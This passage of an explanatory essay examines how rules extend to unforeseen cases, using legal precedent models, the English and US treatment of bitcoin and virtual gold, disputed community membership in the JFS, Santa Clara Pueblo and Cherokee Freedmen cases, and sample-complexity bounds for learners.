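Mullins agrees that this is a kind of overruling, but a limited one. The later court must keep the facts and the verdict, and it can't add a factor that was absent from the original case. However far the court departs from the stated reasons, every verdict required under the result model is still required. Mullins also thinks the practice belongs mainly to courts with the power to overrule, so lower courts would still have to follow the stated reasons.

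Further cases can also make a reason harder to change. Suppose the members next rule for a claimant who is registered and brought in a router that somebody else has used for over a year, again citing the register. This ruling forces no verdicts that the drill ruling didn't already force. But the members can no longer say that a claimant in this position needs both registration and paint, because the router had no painted name. To get around both rulings, they would have to say that paint was essential for the drill and bringing the tool in was essential for the router. Mullins thinks a court could formally do this but would struggle to justify it and would look opportunistic. Even if the members did it, their record would settle ten cases, two more than before the router ruling.

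These replies are persuasive about courts that publish their reasons and expect lawyers to cite them. They are less helpful to an observer who has only watched behavior. If members let the registered person take the drill without saying why, they have given no reason for anyone to follow, so the observer has to work with the result model.

Both models also assume a consistent record, but real records can contain conflicts. Suppose the members ruled against someone who was registered, had painted the tool and had brought it in, because another person had used it for over a year. The losing claim was stronger than the drill claim, which won. The drill ruling therefore requires a win for the next claimant in the same position, while the later ruling requires a loss. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) resolve such conflicts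 by the rank of the courts and the dates of their decisions, which are facts about authority that the factors leave out. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, extends the reason model so that it still gives sensible results when precedents conflict.

### Who chooses the factors

All the counts so far depend on the list of five factors, which somebody had to write. In the dispute over the plane, for example, both models leave the case open if Ana is the claimant. If Ben is the claimant, the reason model forces a win for him, since he is registered and nothing on the list counts against him. The result under the reason model changes with the claimant because no factor on the list counts a rival's painted name against the claimant.

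Adding that factor would make Ben's claim open too. It would also double the number of possible cases to 64, of which the two rulings would settle 16 in the reason model. The share of settled cases would fall from 37.5% to 25%, even though the members had changed only the list.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain that the factors in the legal program CATO come from judges' opinions, in which judges say what they thought relevant and which side it favored. CATO's builders analyzed more cases than the builders of an earlier program, HYPO, and added 12 factors. A community that keeps deciding cases may find new differences as well as settle old ones.

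Choosing a factor also means deciding how much of it is enough. In the workshop, 13 months of use and 20 years of use count as the same factor, so the drill ruling forces the same verdict for both, though the members might reasonably think 20 years was different. Researchers have extended the models to facts that come in degrees, but in Horty's first attempt the reason model collapsed into the result model again. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a repair.

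Bent rules can also return through the choice of factors. A tool's "regholder", defined earlier, is the registered person until the end of 2026 and whoever is holding the tool from then on. The drill's claimant was the registered owner in autumn 2026 and therefore also the regholder. An analyst who replaced "registered" with "regholder" would still get 32 cases, with 8 settled in one model and 12 in the other, and no inconsistency. But with this replacement, if Fay still had Ana's saw in January 2027, the drill ruling would force a win for Fay. The models check whether rulings are consistent in terms of the factors they are given, and both the straight and the bent factor pass that check.

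The members can exclude "regholder" because nobody has ever cited it as a reason. Choosing between straight factors at different levels of generality is harder. Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, compares Mason's case with another trade-secret case, MBL. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures. Mason's competitors could have worked out the information from the product, while MBL's already knew it. If an analyst groups both facts under "the information was available", Mason's victory means that security measures outweigh availability, so MBL should have won too, but it lost. Bench-Capon concludes that only the specific factors should determine which verdicts a precedent forces, and that the general ones are useful for explaining them. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, disagree and argue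 that the model itself should include general factors.

Keeping to specific factors avoids MBL's problem, but the members still have to decide how specific to be. If "registered" means "listed in the book by the door", Dana has no factor in favor of a claim to the design file, so the claim is open. If it means "named as owner in the workshop's records", the computer's list counts, and the drill ruling forces a win for Dana. The members were thinking about a drill when they wrote down "registered" as their reason, and both descriptions were true of that drill.

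## New kinds of asset

Like the workshop's members, legislators and judges choose words such as "vehicle" and "property" with familiar things in mind, and then people invent new things. Bitcoin, the first widely used crypto-token, appeared in January 2009, and English lawyers then had to work out whether anyone could own one. Because judges publish their reasons, readers can ask at each step whether the judges found that an old rule already covered the new asset or whether they changed the rule.

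### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that a word can be clear in every familiar case and still have no settled application to an unforeseen one. He called this open texture. *Finitism and Open-Texture* (Incurvati 2013) quotes his best-known example, in which you see a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people have used "cat" so far does not settle which description to use.

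Some new cases are easy to classify. If a manufacturer brings out a new design of clamp, everybody in the workshop will call it a tool.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Making a rule more exact can remove vagueness but not open texture, because people can't foresee everything the rule might have to cover. Incurvati borrows an invented word, "smidget", from the philosopher Scott Soames. It applies to anything more than four feet tall, doesn't apply to anything less than two feet tall, and has no rule for heights in between. This gap is obvious and one more sentence would close it, but people don't notice a gap in the rule for "cat" until they come across a strange enough animal.

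Open texture also doesn't depend on bent rules such as the 2027 rule. Someone who calls the gigantic creature a cat and someone who refuses to are both continuing the old use of the word in a natural way.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. The penumbra includes some ordinary vagueness as well as open texture. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and had cars in mind. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's enjoyment. Hart argued that the rule can't settle this, because its makers never considered the question.

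The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose a group of veterans wants to put a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule keeps it out.

### Things in possession and things in action

English law traditionally divides personal property (roughly, everything except land) into two classes. A thing in possession is a physical object that someone can hold, such as a chisel. A thing in action is a right that its owner can enforce only by suing somebody, such as a debt. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), a case about whether company shares were things in action, Lord Justice Fry said that all personal things belong to one class or the other and that "the law knows no tertium quid [third thing] between the two".

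A bitcoin doesn't fit either class. It is an entry in a public ledger, the blockchain, and whoever knows a secret number called the private key can transfer it. Nobody can pick a bitcoin up, and a bitcoin wallet stores only the key. A bitcoin is also not a promise by a bank or company, so its holder has nobody to sue for payment.

The classification matters because, as the Law Commission's *Digital assets* (2023) explains, property rights can in principle be enforced against anyone, while a personal right, such as one under a contract, can be enforced only against someone who has taken on a duty. If a thief passes a bitcoin on to a stranger, the victim needs a property right to claim it back from the stranger.

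There are at least four natural ways to continue the old division:

- The list is closed, and anything outside the two classes is not property.
- "Thing in action" covers every kind of property that nobody can touch, so it includes tokens.
- Fry was classifying shares and did not decide whether a third kind of property could exist, so tokens may be one.
- Someone who can exclude others from a digital thing possesses it. In *Henderson v Walker* (2019), a New Zealand court took this view of digital files.

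| How the division continues | Chisel | Debt | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | In possession | In action | Not property |
| Broad class of things in action | In possession | In action | In action |
| Room for a third kind | In possession | In action | Third kind |
| Possession through control | In possession | In action | In possession |

All four are straight rules, and they agree about everything that people ordinarily owned in 1885.

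### The first court rulings

The leading early decision, *AA v Persons Unknown* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020), arose from a ransom. A hacker encrypted a company's computers and demanded bitcoin for the means to unlock them. The company's insurer paid 109.25 bitcoins, worth $950,000, and traced 96 of them to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. In December 2019 it asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, an order that would stop anyone from moving the coins while the insurer tried to recover them. The court could grant this only if bitcoins were property.

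Mr Justice Bryan held that bitcoins were property because they met four criteria from a 1965 case, *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*, which concerned a deserted wife's right to stay in the family home. Under those criteria, property must be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of being taken over by third parties, and to some degree permanent.

To deal with Fry's statement, Bryan adopted the reasoning of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that had published a legal statement on cryptoassets a month earlier. The Taskforce reasoned that neither Fry nor the House of Lords, which affirmed his view in 1886, had meant to exclude new kinds of intangible property, since they had understood "thing in action" very broadly. English courts had since accepted other intangible assets as property, including milk quotas in 2000 and a European carbon emissions allowance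 in 2012.

Bryan therefore presented the decision as applying existing law rather than changing it. But he heard only the insurer's side, and an injunction requires only a serious issue to be tried. Two earlier rulings had assumed, without full reasoning, that cryptocurrencies were property. In 2023 the Court of Appeal supported Bryan's view in another preliminary ruling, *Tulip Trading*, where Lord Justice Birss stated without qualification that a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is property. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), discussed in 3PB's *Three Months On* (2026), the High Court applied the Ainsworth criteria to a different token, Tether, and reached the same result.

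### The Law Commission's third category

In March 2020, the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, to review the subject. The Commission asked 47 questions in its 2022 consultation and received 81 responses. It made very few recommendations in its final report because it concluded that judge-made law could generally already accommodate digital assets.

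The Commission also wrote that courts had "deliberately and iteratively redefined" which things could be property, and that Fry's statement was "no longer entirely correct". This suggests that the statement was once correct and that judges changed the law, whereas Bryan reasoned that Fry had never meant to exclude such assets. A bitcoin owner has the same rights today on either account. But a solicitor asked in 2010 whether bitcoins were property could have answered confidently only if Bryan's account is right, and only by anticipating it.

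The Commission proposed criteria for a third category of property. A thing must consist of data in an electronic medium, exist independently of people and of the legal system, and be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with someone else's. For example, if Ana spends a bitcoin, Ben can't spend it too.

Chen's design file would probably fail this test, because Dana can sell a hundred copies and Chen will still have the original. Copyright might protect the drawing, but that is a different right from owning the file the way one owns a chisel. The Commission's distinction between things people can copy and things they can only transfer is reasonable, but the workshop's rules don't include it, because copying had never been an issue with planes and clamps.

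### What the 2025 Act settles

The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on December 2, 2025. Under its one substantive section, a single sentence, a thing (including a digital or electronic one) is not excluded from property rights merely because it belongs to neither of the two traditional classes.

The sentence rejects this argument:

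1. All personal property is either in possession or in action.
2. A bitcoin is neither.
3. Therefore a bitcoin is not property.

The Act contradicts the first premise, but this does not show that a bitcoin, or anything else, is property. The Act doesn't mention bitcoin, set criteria for a third category or specify what an owner can do when somebody takes a digital asset. Its explanatory notes confirm that Parliament left the courts to decide the status of particular things.

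Suppose the workshop's members voted that a thing can have an owner even if it has no line in the register and no handle to paint. Dana could no longer argue that Chen's file has no owner because the register has no line for it. But the vote would not make Chen the owner, or even establish that the file has an owner.

Whether Parliament changed the rule depends on what the rule was before. A lawyer who thought the list was closed would conclude that the Act opened it, while one who accepted Bryan's reasoning would conclude that it removed a doubt and left the law much as it was. The Act's wording is consistent with both views, because it states what the law is but not whether the law was different before.

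### Rulings in 2026

In January 2026 the Court of Appeal considered whether someone could steal "gold pieces" in the online game Old School Runescape. Prosecutors alleged that an employee of the game's developer, Jagex, had got into 68 players' accounts, taken about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them. The gold pieces had a trading value of £543,123 outside the game. Jagex's terms prohibited such sales and stated that virtual currency was not the players' "own private property".

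The trial judge had ruled that the game's gold pieces were not property. They met the Ainsworth criteria, but the judge thought they were not rivalrous, because the supply was infinite and a new player could acquire some without taking any from existing players. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), Lord Justice Popplewell disagreed. The supply of paper clips has no fixed limit either, but each paper clip is property, and once a player spends a particular gold piece, nobody else can use that one. The gold pieces are also permanent enough to be property, since even a melting ice lolly is.

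The decision was based mainly on the purpose of the Theft Act 1968, which defines property to include "other intangible property". Popplewell held that this covers anything people would ordinarily describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. It doesn't have to be property in civil law. For example, a court will not help one drug dealer recover drugs from another, but the second dealer can still be guilty of stealing them. The ruling therefore settled that gold pieces can be stolen, but not whether players own them in civil law. Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* reports that the Supreme Court later refused permission to appeal.

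The court didn't need the 2025 Act because it was applying a statute from 1968, whose words it treated as wide enough to cover gold pieces. The Law Commission, by contrast, had provisionally concluded in 2022 that assets inside games would not qualify for its third category, then left the matter open in 2023. In its 2024 supplementary report, it described most in-game purchases as very unlikely to meet the existing requirements for property.

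In March 2026 the High Court considered what the owner of a token can do when someone takes it. A husband alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that gave access to his bitcoins, then transferred 2,323 bitcoins, whose value ranged from £160 million to £180 million during the case. She denied involvement, and the court did not decide whether the allegation was true. The husband sued for conversion, the civil wrong of dealing with someone else's goods in a way that conflicts with the owner's rights. A person can be liable even if they acted innocently.

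Both sides accepted that bitcoin was property and that the husband owned these coins. They disagreed only about what Hindriks and Guala call the status rule, which determines what an owner can do. The husband's lawyers argued that it was illogical to recognize bitcoin as property and then deny its owner the usual protections. Courts in New York and Canada had already extended the tort of conversion to some intangible things.

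In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li* (2026), Mr Justice Cotter rejected the claim for conversion. A majority of the House of Lords had confined conversion to physical things in *OBG v Allan* (2007), and Cotter held that its reasoning also excluded the third category of property. He allowed the husband to pursue other claims, including one for the return of the coins, and left open whether courts might develop a new civil wrong for digital assets. In this case the existing rule already determined how to treat the new asset, and Cotter declined to change the rule.

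Together, the two rulings mean that someone can be guilty of stealing a digital asset whose owner cannot sue for conversion, as Lewis Silkin's *Cryptoassets conversion and the limits of available remedies* (2026) points out. Lawyers disagree about how much the Act has achieved. Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion* answers "maybe, but it's not certain yet" to the question of whether digital assets are a third category of property. Solicitors Journal's *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act* says it would take a brave lawyer to argue that cryptocurrencies are not property now, but warns against extending property too far to other virtual assets.

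### Whether a token is a security in the United States

American regulators have had to ask a different question about tokens, which is whether selling one means selling a security, as selling company shares does. Securities law exists largely to make sellers give investors the information they need. The main test comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A Florida company had sold strips of orange grove together with contracts to tend the trees and share the profits. The court held that this was an investment contract, one kind of security, because people were:

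1. investing money,
2. in a common enterprise,
3. with an expectation of profit,
4. from the efforts of others.

The strips of grove were land, and nobody doubted that the buyers could own them. So an asset can be ordinary property even when the arrangement for selling it is a security.

In July 2023 two judges of the same federal court in New York applied the test to tokens in different ways. Judge Analisa Torres held that the company Ripple had sold its token, XRP, as a security to institutions that bought directly from it, but not to people who bought through exchanges. She reasoned that buyers on an exchange couldn't know whether their money was going to Ripple or to some other seller, so they had less reason to expect profit from Ripple's efforts. Less than three weeks later, in a case against the company Terraform, Judge Jed Rakoff declined to draw that distinction. He reasoned that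 if a company publicly promises to make its token more valuable, people who buy it on an exchange may rely on that promise just as institutions do.

Both judges extended the 1946 test in a straightforward way. Torres emphasized what a buyer knows about where the money goes, and Rakoff emphasized what the company has led the public to expect. The buyers of orange groves dealt directly with the company that made the promises, so the original case did not separate the two.

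No appeal court settled the difference in Ripple's case, because both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025. By then the SEC had changed its approach. It had sued the exchange Coinbase in 2023, claiming that several tokens traded there were securities, but it dropped the case in February 2025. Congress openly changed the rule in July 2025, when it excluded payment stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value) issued by approved companies from the definition of a security. In November 2025, with the wording of the Howey test unchanged, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that most tokens then trading were not themselves securities, although someone could sell them as part of an investment contract.

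A bitcoin can thus be property under English law without being a security under American law, and neither classification need be wrong. The English court has to decide who can recover the coin, while the American regulator has to decide whether its buyers need protection as investors. A learner that looked for a single correct class for each object would mistake these answers to different questions for conflicting evidence.

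### What the record before 2009 could show

A learner who had studied every English ownership dispute up to the end of 2008 would have found none involving a bitcoin. Another million disputes over chisels and debts would not have helped the learner choose among the four ways of continuing Fry's division, because the case that would distinguish them involved a kind of thing that did not yet exist.

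Earlier cases gave the learner some evidence against a closed list of kinds of property. Courts had already accepted milk quotas as property, and in 1987 judges hearing an appeal from Hong Kong had held that export quotas could be stolen although they were not things in action. But governments create quotas, while bitcoin works without any government's support, and a lawyer could reasonably have argued that this difference was important. The learner might have predicted that English judges would accept tokens as property, but it would have been predicting their answer to a new question.

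The learner would have been better placed to predict the outcome on conversion. The House of Lords had confined conversion to physical things in 2007, two years before bitcoin appeared, and Cotter relied on that decision in 2026. But New York's highest court had allowed a claim for conversion of electronic data, also in 2007, so the learner would have needed to know which court was going to decide to make the right prediction.

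Later disputes supplied much of the missing evidence about bitcoin. CMS's *Crypto Disputes Report 2026* identified 206 High Court claims between 2017 and 2025 that materially concerned cryptoassets. A learner trained on those claims would have good reason to expect a court to treat bitcoin as property. It would have much less evidence about Runescape's gold pieces, which one court found not to be rivalrous and another, using the same definition, found rivalrous.

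## Disputed membership

The judges who disagreed about Runescape's gold pieces all knew who was a judge and which court could overrule the other. Similarly, whatever the workshop's members decide about the design file, everyone knows whose votes count. Disputes over membership are harder because the members' agreement would settle the rule, but people disagree about who the members are.

### The circle

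Each of these statements is plausible:

1. A conventional rule is in force in a community if the community accepts it.
2. The community consists of its members.
3. Who is a member depends on the membership rule in force.

To find out which membership rule is in force, you have to know whose acceptance counts, which depends on the membership rule itself. A rule about tools doesn't create this circularity because it doesn't determine who the members are.

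Suppose the workshop's 30 members all pay dues and use the benches every week, so nobody has had to ask which of these makes them members. Then 40 helpers start coming who repair the machines and use the benches every week but pay nothing. Under the dues rule, anyone who pays is a member, and under the bench rule, anyone who uses the benches every week is. Of the 30 payers, 28 accept the dues rule. The other two and all 40 helpers accept the bench rule.

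| Rule | Members under this rule | Members who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Dues rule | 30 payers | 28 of 30 |
| Bench rule | 30 payers and 40 helpers | 42 of 70 |

Each rule has the support of most of the people it counts as members. The payers can regard the helpers as guests who have misunderstood the workshop's rule, while the helpers can regard the 28 as a minority who refuse to follow it. This can't happen with rival rules about files, since the same 30 people vote on both and at most one rule can have a majority. Requiring unanimity wouldn't remove the problem, because if two congregations each believe that the other has left the faith, each can unanimously accept a rule that excludes the other.

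Lewis defines what makes a regularity a convention in a given population, so his definition doesn't settle who belongs to that population. It could be applied to the payers alone or to the payers and helpers together.

The circle also affects Kripke's appeal to the community. Sillari quotes Kripke's remark that someone whose answers agree with the community's in enough cases "is admitted in the community as an adder". This test works for one newcomer joining a settled group. But suppose half a town adds, the other half quadds, and nobody has yet done a sum on which the two differ. Everyone passes everyone else's tests, and there seems to be one community. Once such a sum comes up, each half can apply Kripke's test, conclude that the other half can't add, and count itself as the community. If the halves instead continue to accept each other as members, the community has no agreed answer to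 the sum.

### Who counted as Jewish for a school in London

JFS, a Jewish school in London, had more applicants than places and gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi, an Orthodox authority, recognized as Jewish. In 2007 it turned down a boy whom the courts called M. The Office regarded his father as Jewish but considered only the mother's status relevant. M's mother was Italian and had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue before he was born. Masorti, Reform and Progressive Jews recognized her conversion, but the Office did not.

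The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009) records broad agreement between the two sides. Rabbi Tony Bayfield, the head of the Reform movement, wrote that, as far as he knew, all Jewish institutions worldwide determine Jewish identity by descent or conversion. Liberal Judaism, with about 8% of British synagogue affiliations, also accepts descent through the father. Otherwise the denominations differed mainly over what a conversion requires, and Lord Phillips saw no evidence of different standards until recent times. In the first half of the twentieth century, over 97% of Jews who worshipped in Britain did so in Orthodox synagogues. Even now only 30 or 40 people a year convert to Orthodox Judaism there. The long record of agreement therefore contained very few cases that could show whose standard of conversion counted.

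M's father couldn't ask an English court to rule on Jewish religious law. He argued instead that the school's policy was racial discrimination, and five of the nine judges agreed. They held that a test of descent from a Jewish mother is a test of ethnic origin, so the policy broke the Race Relations Act 1976 even though the motive was religious. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2009), two of the other four judges thought the policy was unlawful indirect discrimination, and two thought it was lawful.

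The judges also had to consider what makes someone a member of an ethnic group. Under a test Lord Fraser set out in a 1983 case, a person who joins such a group is a member if they feel that they are one and other members accept them. This is circular again, since Masorti Jews accepted M's mother and the Office did not. Lord Phillips avoided the circularity by pointing out that the Act also covers ethnic origins, which depend on descent and not on whether anyone accepts M today.

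The ruling ended the admissions policy but not the disagreement about conversion. The parties had already resolved the question of M's place. After losing in the Court of Appeal, JFS had adopted a test of religious practice that included synagogue attendance. Lord Brown, dissenting, objected that the Court of Appeal had insisted on "a non-Jewish definition of who is Jewish". The JC's *This ruling creates more problems than it resolves* warned that the school might have to justify the new test in court too, because it could indirectly favor children who passed the old one.

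### Who could decide at Santa Clara

The Santa Clara Pueblo is a Native American tribe in New Mexico. In 1939 its council passed an ordinance that grants membership to children of two members and to children whose father is the only member parent, but not to children whose mother is the only member parent. Nobody can join by naturalization.

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), decided by the US District Court for the District of New Mexico, mentions eight surviving children. Martinez and one of those children, Audrey, sued the tribe, arguing that the ordinance discriminated by sex and ancestry. They didn't challenge the rule for children of two members or the ban on naturalization, so the sides disagreed only about the children of marriages with outsiders.

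The trial judge found that the Martinez children had grown up on the reservation, spoke the Tewa language and were culturally Santa Claran for all practical purposes. But they couldn't vote in tribal elections, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after their mother died. The Pueblo's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that the ordinance had put existing unwritten rules into writing, but the lower courts considered the rule fairly recent.

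The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that "the people of Santa Clara" should decide which traditions to preserve because they have to live with the decision. Audrey Martinez also had to live with it, but the parties disputed whether she was one of those people. An appeals court reversed the ruling, partly because it thought the ordinance didn't rationally identify who was culturally Santa Claran.

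In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court reversed the result again without deciding whether the ordinance was discriminatory. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 requires tribes to give people equal protection under tribal law. But the majority held that tribes were immune from this kind of suit, and that Congress had allowed people to go to federal court under the Act only to challenge their detention. It added that a tribe's right to define its own membership is central to its existence as an independent political community.

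The ruling ended the lawsuit and left the ordinance in force. The Martinez family could still take their complaint to the tribe's own institutions, but the council that had passed the ordinance also served as Santa Clara's court. Justice White, the only dissenter, could not believe that Congress had meant to leave these rights to the authorities accused of violating them.

### The Cherokee Freedmen

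Some members of the Cherokee Nation held Black people as slaves before the American Civil War. In an 1866 treaty with the United States, the nation agreed that the freed people, known as the Freedmen, and their descendants "shall have all the rights of native Cherokees". The nation amended its constitution later that year to make them citizens, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *The Cherokee Nation v. Raymond Nash* (2017). In 1874 the nation's principal chief assured Congress that they had equal rights, including rights to land and money.

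The agreement broke down in 1883, when the national council limited a payment for tribal land to citizens "by Cherokee blood". Chief Dennis Bushyhead vetoed the measure as a violation of the treaty and the constitution, but the council overrode him. In 1886 it declared that the Freedmen's rights had never included a share in the land. Both sides still accepted that the Freedmen were citizens but disagreed about what citizens could claim.

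In 2007 the dispute extended to citizenship, when the nation's voters amended the constitution to limit it to Cherokees by blood and two groups the nation had earlier adopted, the Delaware and Shawnee Cherokees. WGBH's *Judge rules that Cherokee Freedmen have right to tribal citizenship* (2017) reports that 2,800 Freedmen lost their membership. Everyone still agreed that descendants of native Cherokees were eligible, but they disagreed about whether the criterion was descent by blood or descent from the people covered by the treaty.

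According to the Cherokee Nation Supreme Court's *In re* (2021), the tribal council voted 17–0 in 2009 to ask a federal court what the treaty meant and to be bound by the answer. In August 2017 Judge Thomas Hogan ruled for the Freedmen. He held that the nation could continue to define its own membership, but that the treaty required it to treat native Cherokees and the Freedmen's descendants equally.

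Two days later the Cherokee Nation's Supreme Court made the ruling enforceable within the nation, and in February 2021 it struck the words "by blood" from the constitution and laws. It held that these words had never been valid, so the 2007 amendment never had any effect. The Freedmen's right to citizenship did not come from the constitution alone, so the members could not remove it by amending the constitution. Yet in August 2011 the same court had dismissed a challenge to the Freedmen's exclusion, according to *Cherokee Nation SCT Strikes "By Blood" from Cherokee Constitution* on the law blog Turtle Talk.

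This largely ended the legal dispute, though some political disagreement remained. Native News Online reported about 8,500 enrolled citizens of Freedmen descent. Three councillors, including two who had voted for the 2009 resolution, had tried to intervene in the case, but the court held that they lacked standing. Kushner (2021), in *Removing "by blood"*, criticized the court for changing the constitution "unilaterally". The neighboring Muscogee (Creek) Nation's highest court resolved a similar dispute the same way, relying on that nation's 1866 treaty (JURIST, *Muscogee top court rules descendants of formerly enslaved people eligible*, 2025).

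### Three ways out of the circle

One proposal is to let the people whose membership nobody disputes decide who else is a member. In the workshop, the 30 payers are members under both rules, so they would vote, choosing the dues rule by 28 to 2.

But this procedure favors the narrower rule. The bench rule admits everyone the dues rule admits, and more, so only members under the dues rule are members under both. Letting everyone with a serious claim vote would favor the other side, and the bench rule would win by 42 to 28. The result therefore depends on who may vote. An uncontested core may still decide to let others in, since many of its members may prefer the wider rule. At Santa Clara, though, Audrey Martinez would have had to persuade the core without having a vote on her own status.

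An outside body can avoid this difficulty because its standing doesn't depend on the disputed rule, but it may replace the community's rule instead of finding out what that rule is. The English judges applied a law against racial discrimination, and JFS ended up with a test that no Jewish denomination had proposed as a definition of who is Jewish. The trial judge in the Santa Clara case feared that overriding a tribe's decisions about membership would destroy its identity "under the guise of saving it". Refusing to intervene, however, leaves the decision with whoever already holds power.

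Consent makes an outside ruling easier to defend, as in the Cherokee case, where the council had asked for one. But the council's authority to consent for the community depends partly on who was entitled to elect it. The consent behind the treaty is also open to question, because after the Civil War American commissioners told the tribes allied with the Confederacy that any new treaty must provide for the people they freed, either by incorporating them as equals or in some other suitable way. Still, the Cherokee negotiators reportedly raised no objection to the terms on the Freedmen, and their government acted on those terms for years. The courts therefore had a promise that predated the dispute, which the judges in the other two cases did not have.

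The remaining option is to accept that there are several communities, each with its own rule. M was then Jewish by the Masorti standard but not by the Orthodox one, without contradiction. Lewis's definition allows this, since two populations can each have their own convention. Religious denominations can live with such a difference for a long time.

Treating groups that disagree as separate communities is much less useful when they have to share something. JFS had a limited number of places, and a bench in the workshop can't belong to two clubs that each exclude the other. In 1866, the Cherokee delegates who had sided with the Confederacy asked to separate from the rest of the nation, but the other delegation insisted on keeping it whole. Audrey Martinez wanted to belong to the Santa Clara Pueblo, and recognition by another community would not have let her vote in the Pueblo or stay in her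 mother's house. Separating communities also undermines Kripke's appeal to the community to explain how individuals can be wrong. If everyone who disagrees can count as a separate community, a lone quadder is a community of one and never gets a sum wrong.

### Learning from one side's records

Suppose a learner has only the minutes of the workshop's meetings, which only people who pay dues may attend. The minutes show 28 of 30 people accepting the dues rule, and none of the 40 helpers appears in them. The learner will probably conclude that the workshop has a clear rule with a little dissent. If it checks its predictions against next year's minutes, it will do very well, because the same people wrote both years' minutes. More minutes would make it more confident but would add no information about the helpers.

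The learner has adopted the payers' answer to the disputed question and their view of whose behavior counts as evidence. Even a learner good at inferring which group a norm covers would need to see how both groups behave.

A learner could make the same mistake in the court cases. If trained on the Office of the Chief Rabbi's decisions, it would classify M as not Jewish, while a learner trained on the records of his parents' synagogue would classify him as Jewish. The two would agree about most other children, so a test on ordinary cases would hardly distinguish them. At Santa Clara, a list of voters would leave out Audrey Martinez, but a record of who spoke Tewa and took part in pueblo life would include her. A learner that had studied the Cherokee Nation's court rulings up to the end of 2011 would have had good reason to expect the Freedmen's exclusion to stand. But in 2021 the nation's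 highest court declared that earlier rulings contradicting the 2017 decision were no longer binding.

A learner can avoid some of this by recording who made each decision. Both sides of the JFS case could accept the statement "The Office of the Chief Rabbi does not recognize M as Jewish". A learner that stores only "M is not Jewish" has adopted the Office's position.

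## What a learner can infer from observed practice

A learner that records who made each decision still has to predict cases that its records don't contain. If it gives equal weight to every extension that fits the records, it learns nothing about the next case, as the workshop's 1,024 extensions showed. People and machines can learn rules from examples because they consider only some of the possible rules, or favor some over others, before they see any examples. Computer scientists call this starting preference an inductive bias, using "bias" without implying a fault.

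### How many examples a learner needs

A standard result in learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, shows how much depends on the set of candidate rules. Suppose a learner has a finite set of candidates and settles on one that fits every example it has seen. That rule will probably be nearly right if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of examples, each an independent random draw from the same source.
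- H is the set of candidate rules, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε is the error the learner will accept, meaning the share of further cases from the same source that its rule gets wrong.
- δ is the risk the learner will accept of drawing unrepresentative examples and ending up with a rule that is worse than that.

A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| candidates are this bad, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

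For example, suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts describe each case, so there are 2²⁰ possible cases, a little over a million. A learner might consider only rules that require some of these facts and ignore the rest. Each fact is either required or ignored, so there are also 2²⁰ candidate rules. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner needs about 338 examples. If the learner instead allows every possible assignment of verdicts to cases, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 candidate rules, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, almost 14 times the number of cases. The formula overestimates how many are needed, but this learner must still see most of the cases, because the verdict on one case gives no information about the others.

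A learner can benefit from an inductive bias without excluding any rule completely. It can give each rule a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to one. The formula then has ln(1/w) in place of ln|H|, where w is the weight of the rule the learner settles on. A rule with a weight of one half needs 74 examples, and one with a weight of one in a billion needs 475. The learner can therefore consider bent rules such as the 2027 rule while giving them little weight.

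If the workshop's observer considers only the register rule, the name rule and the bringer rule, the formula gives 82 examples, so 200 random disputes are more than enough for the guarantee. But they don't show which rule is in force, because all three fit. The guarantee applies to each rule, so each will probably be right in at least 95% of disputes like the first 200. No dispute like the one over Ana's unrepainted plane came up among the 200, so the observer can be 95% confident only that such disputes make up less than about 1.5% of the total. A rule could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

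Chen's design file is a bigger problem. The guarantee covers only further cases from the same source as the examples, which came from a workshop where people quarrelled over tools. Once members start keeping designs on the computer, disputes come from a different source. Another 10,000 disputes over planes and clamps would strengthen the guarantee for those tools but would not extend it to files. Similarly, a learner that had studied English property disputes up to 2008 would have had no guarantee about bitcoin.

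### Narrow evidence and narrow rules

Bayesian learners use weights throughout. They start with a probability for each rule and revise it as examples arrive:

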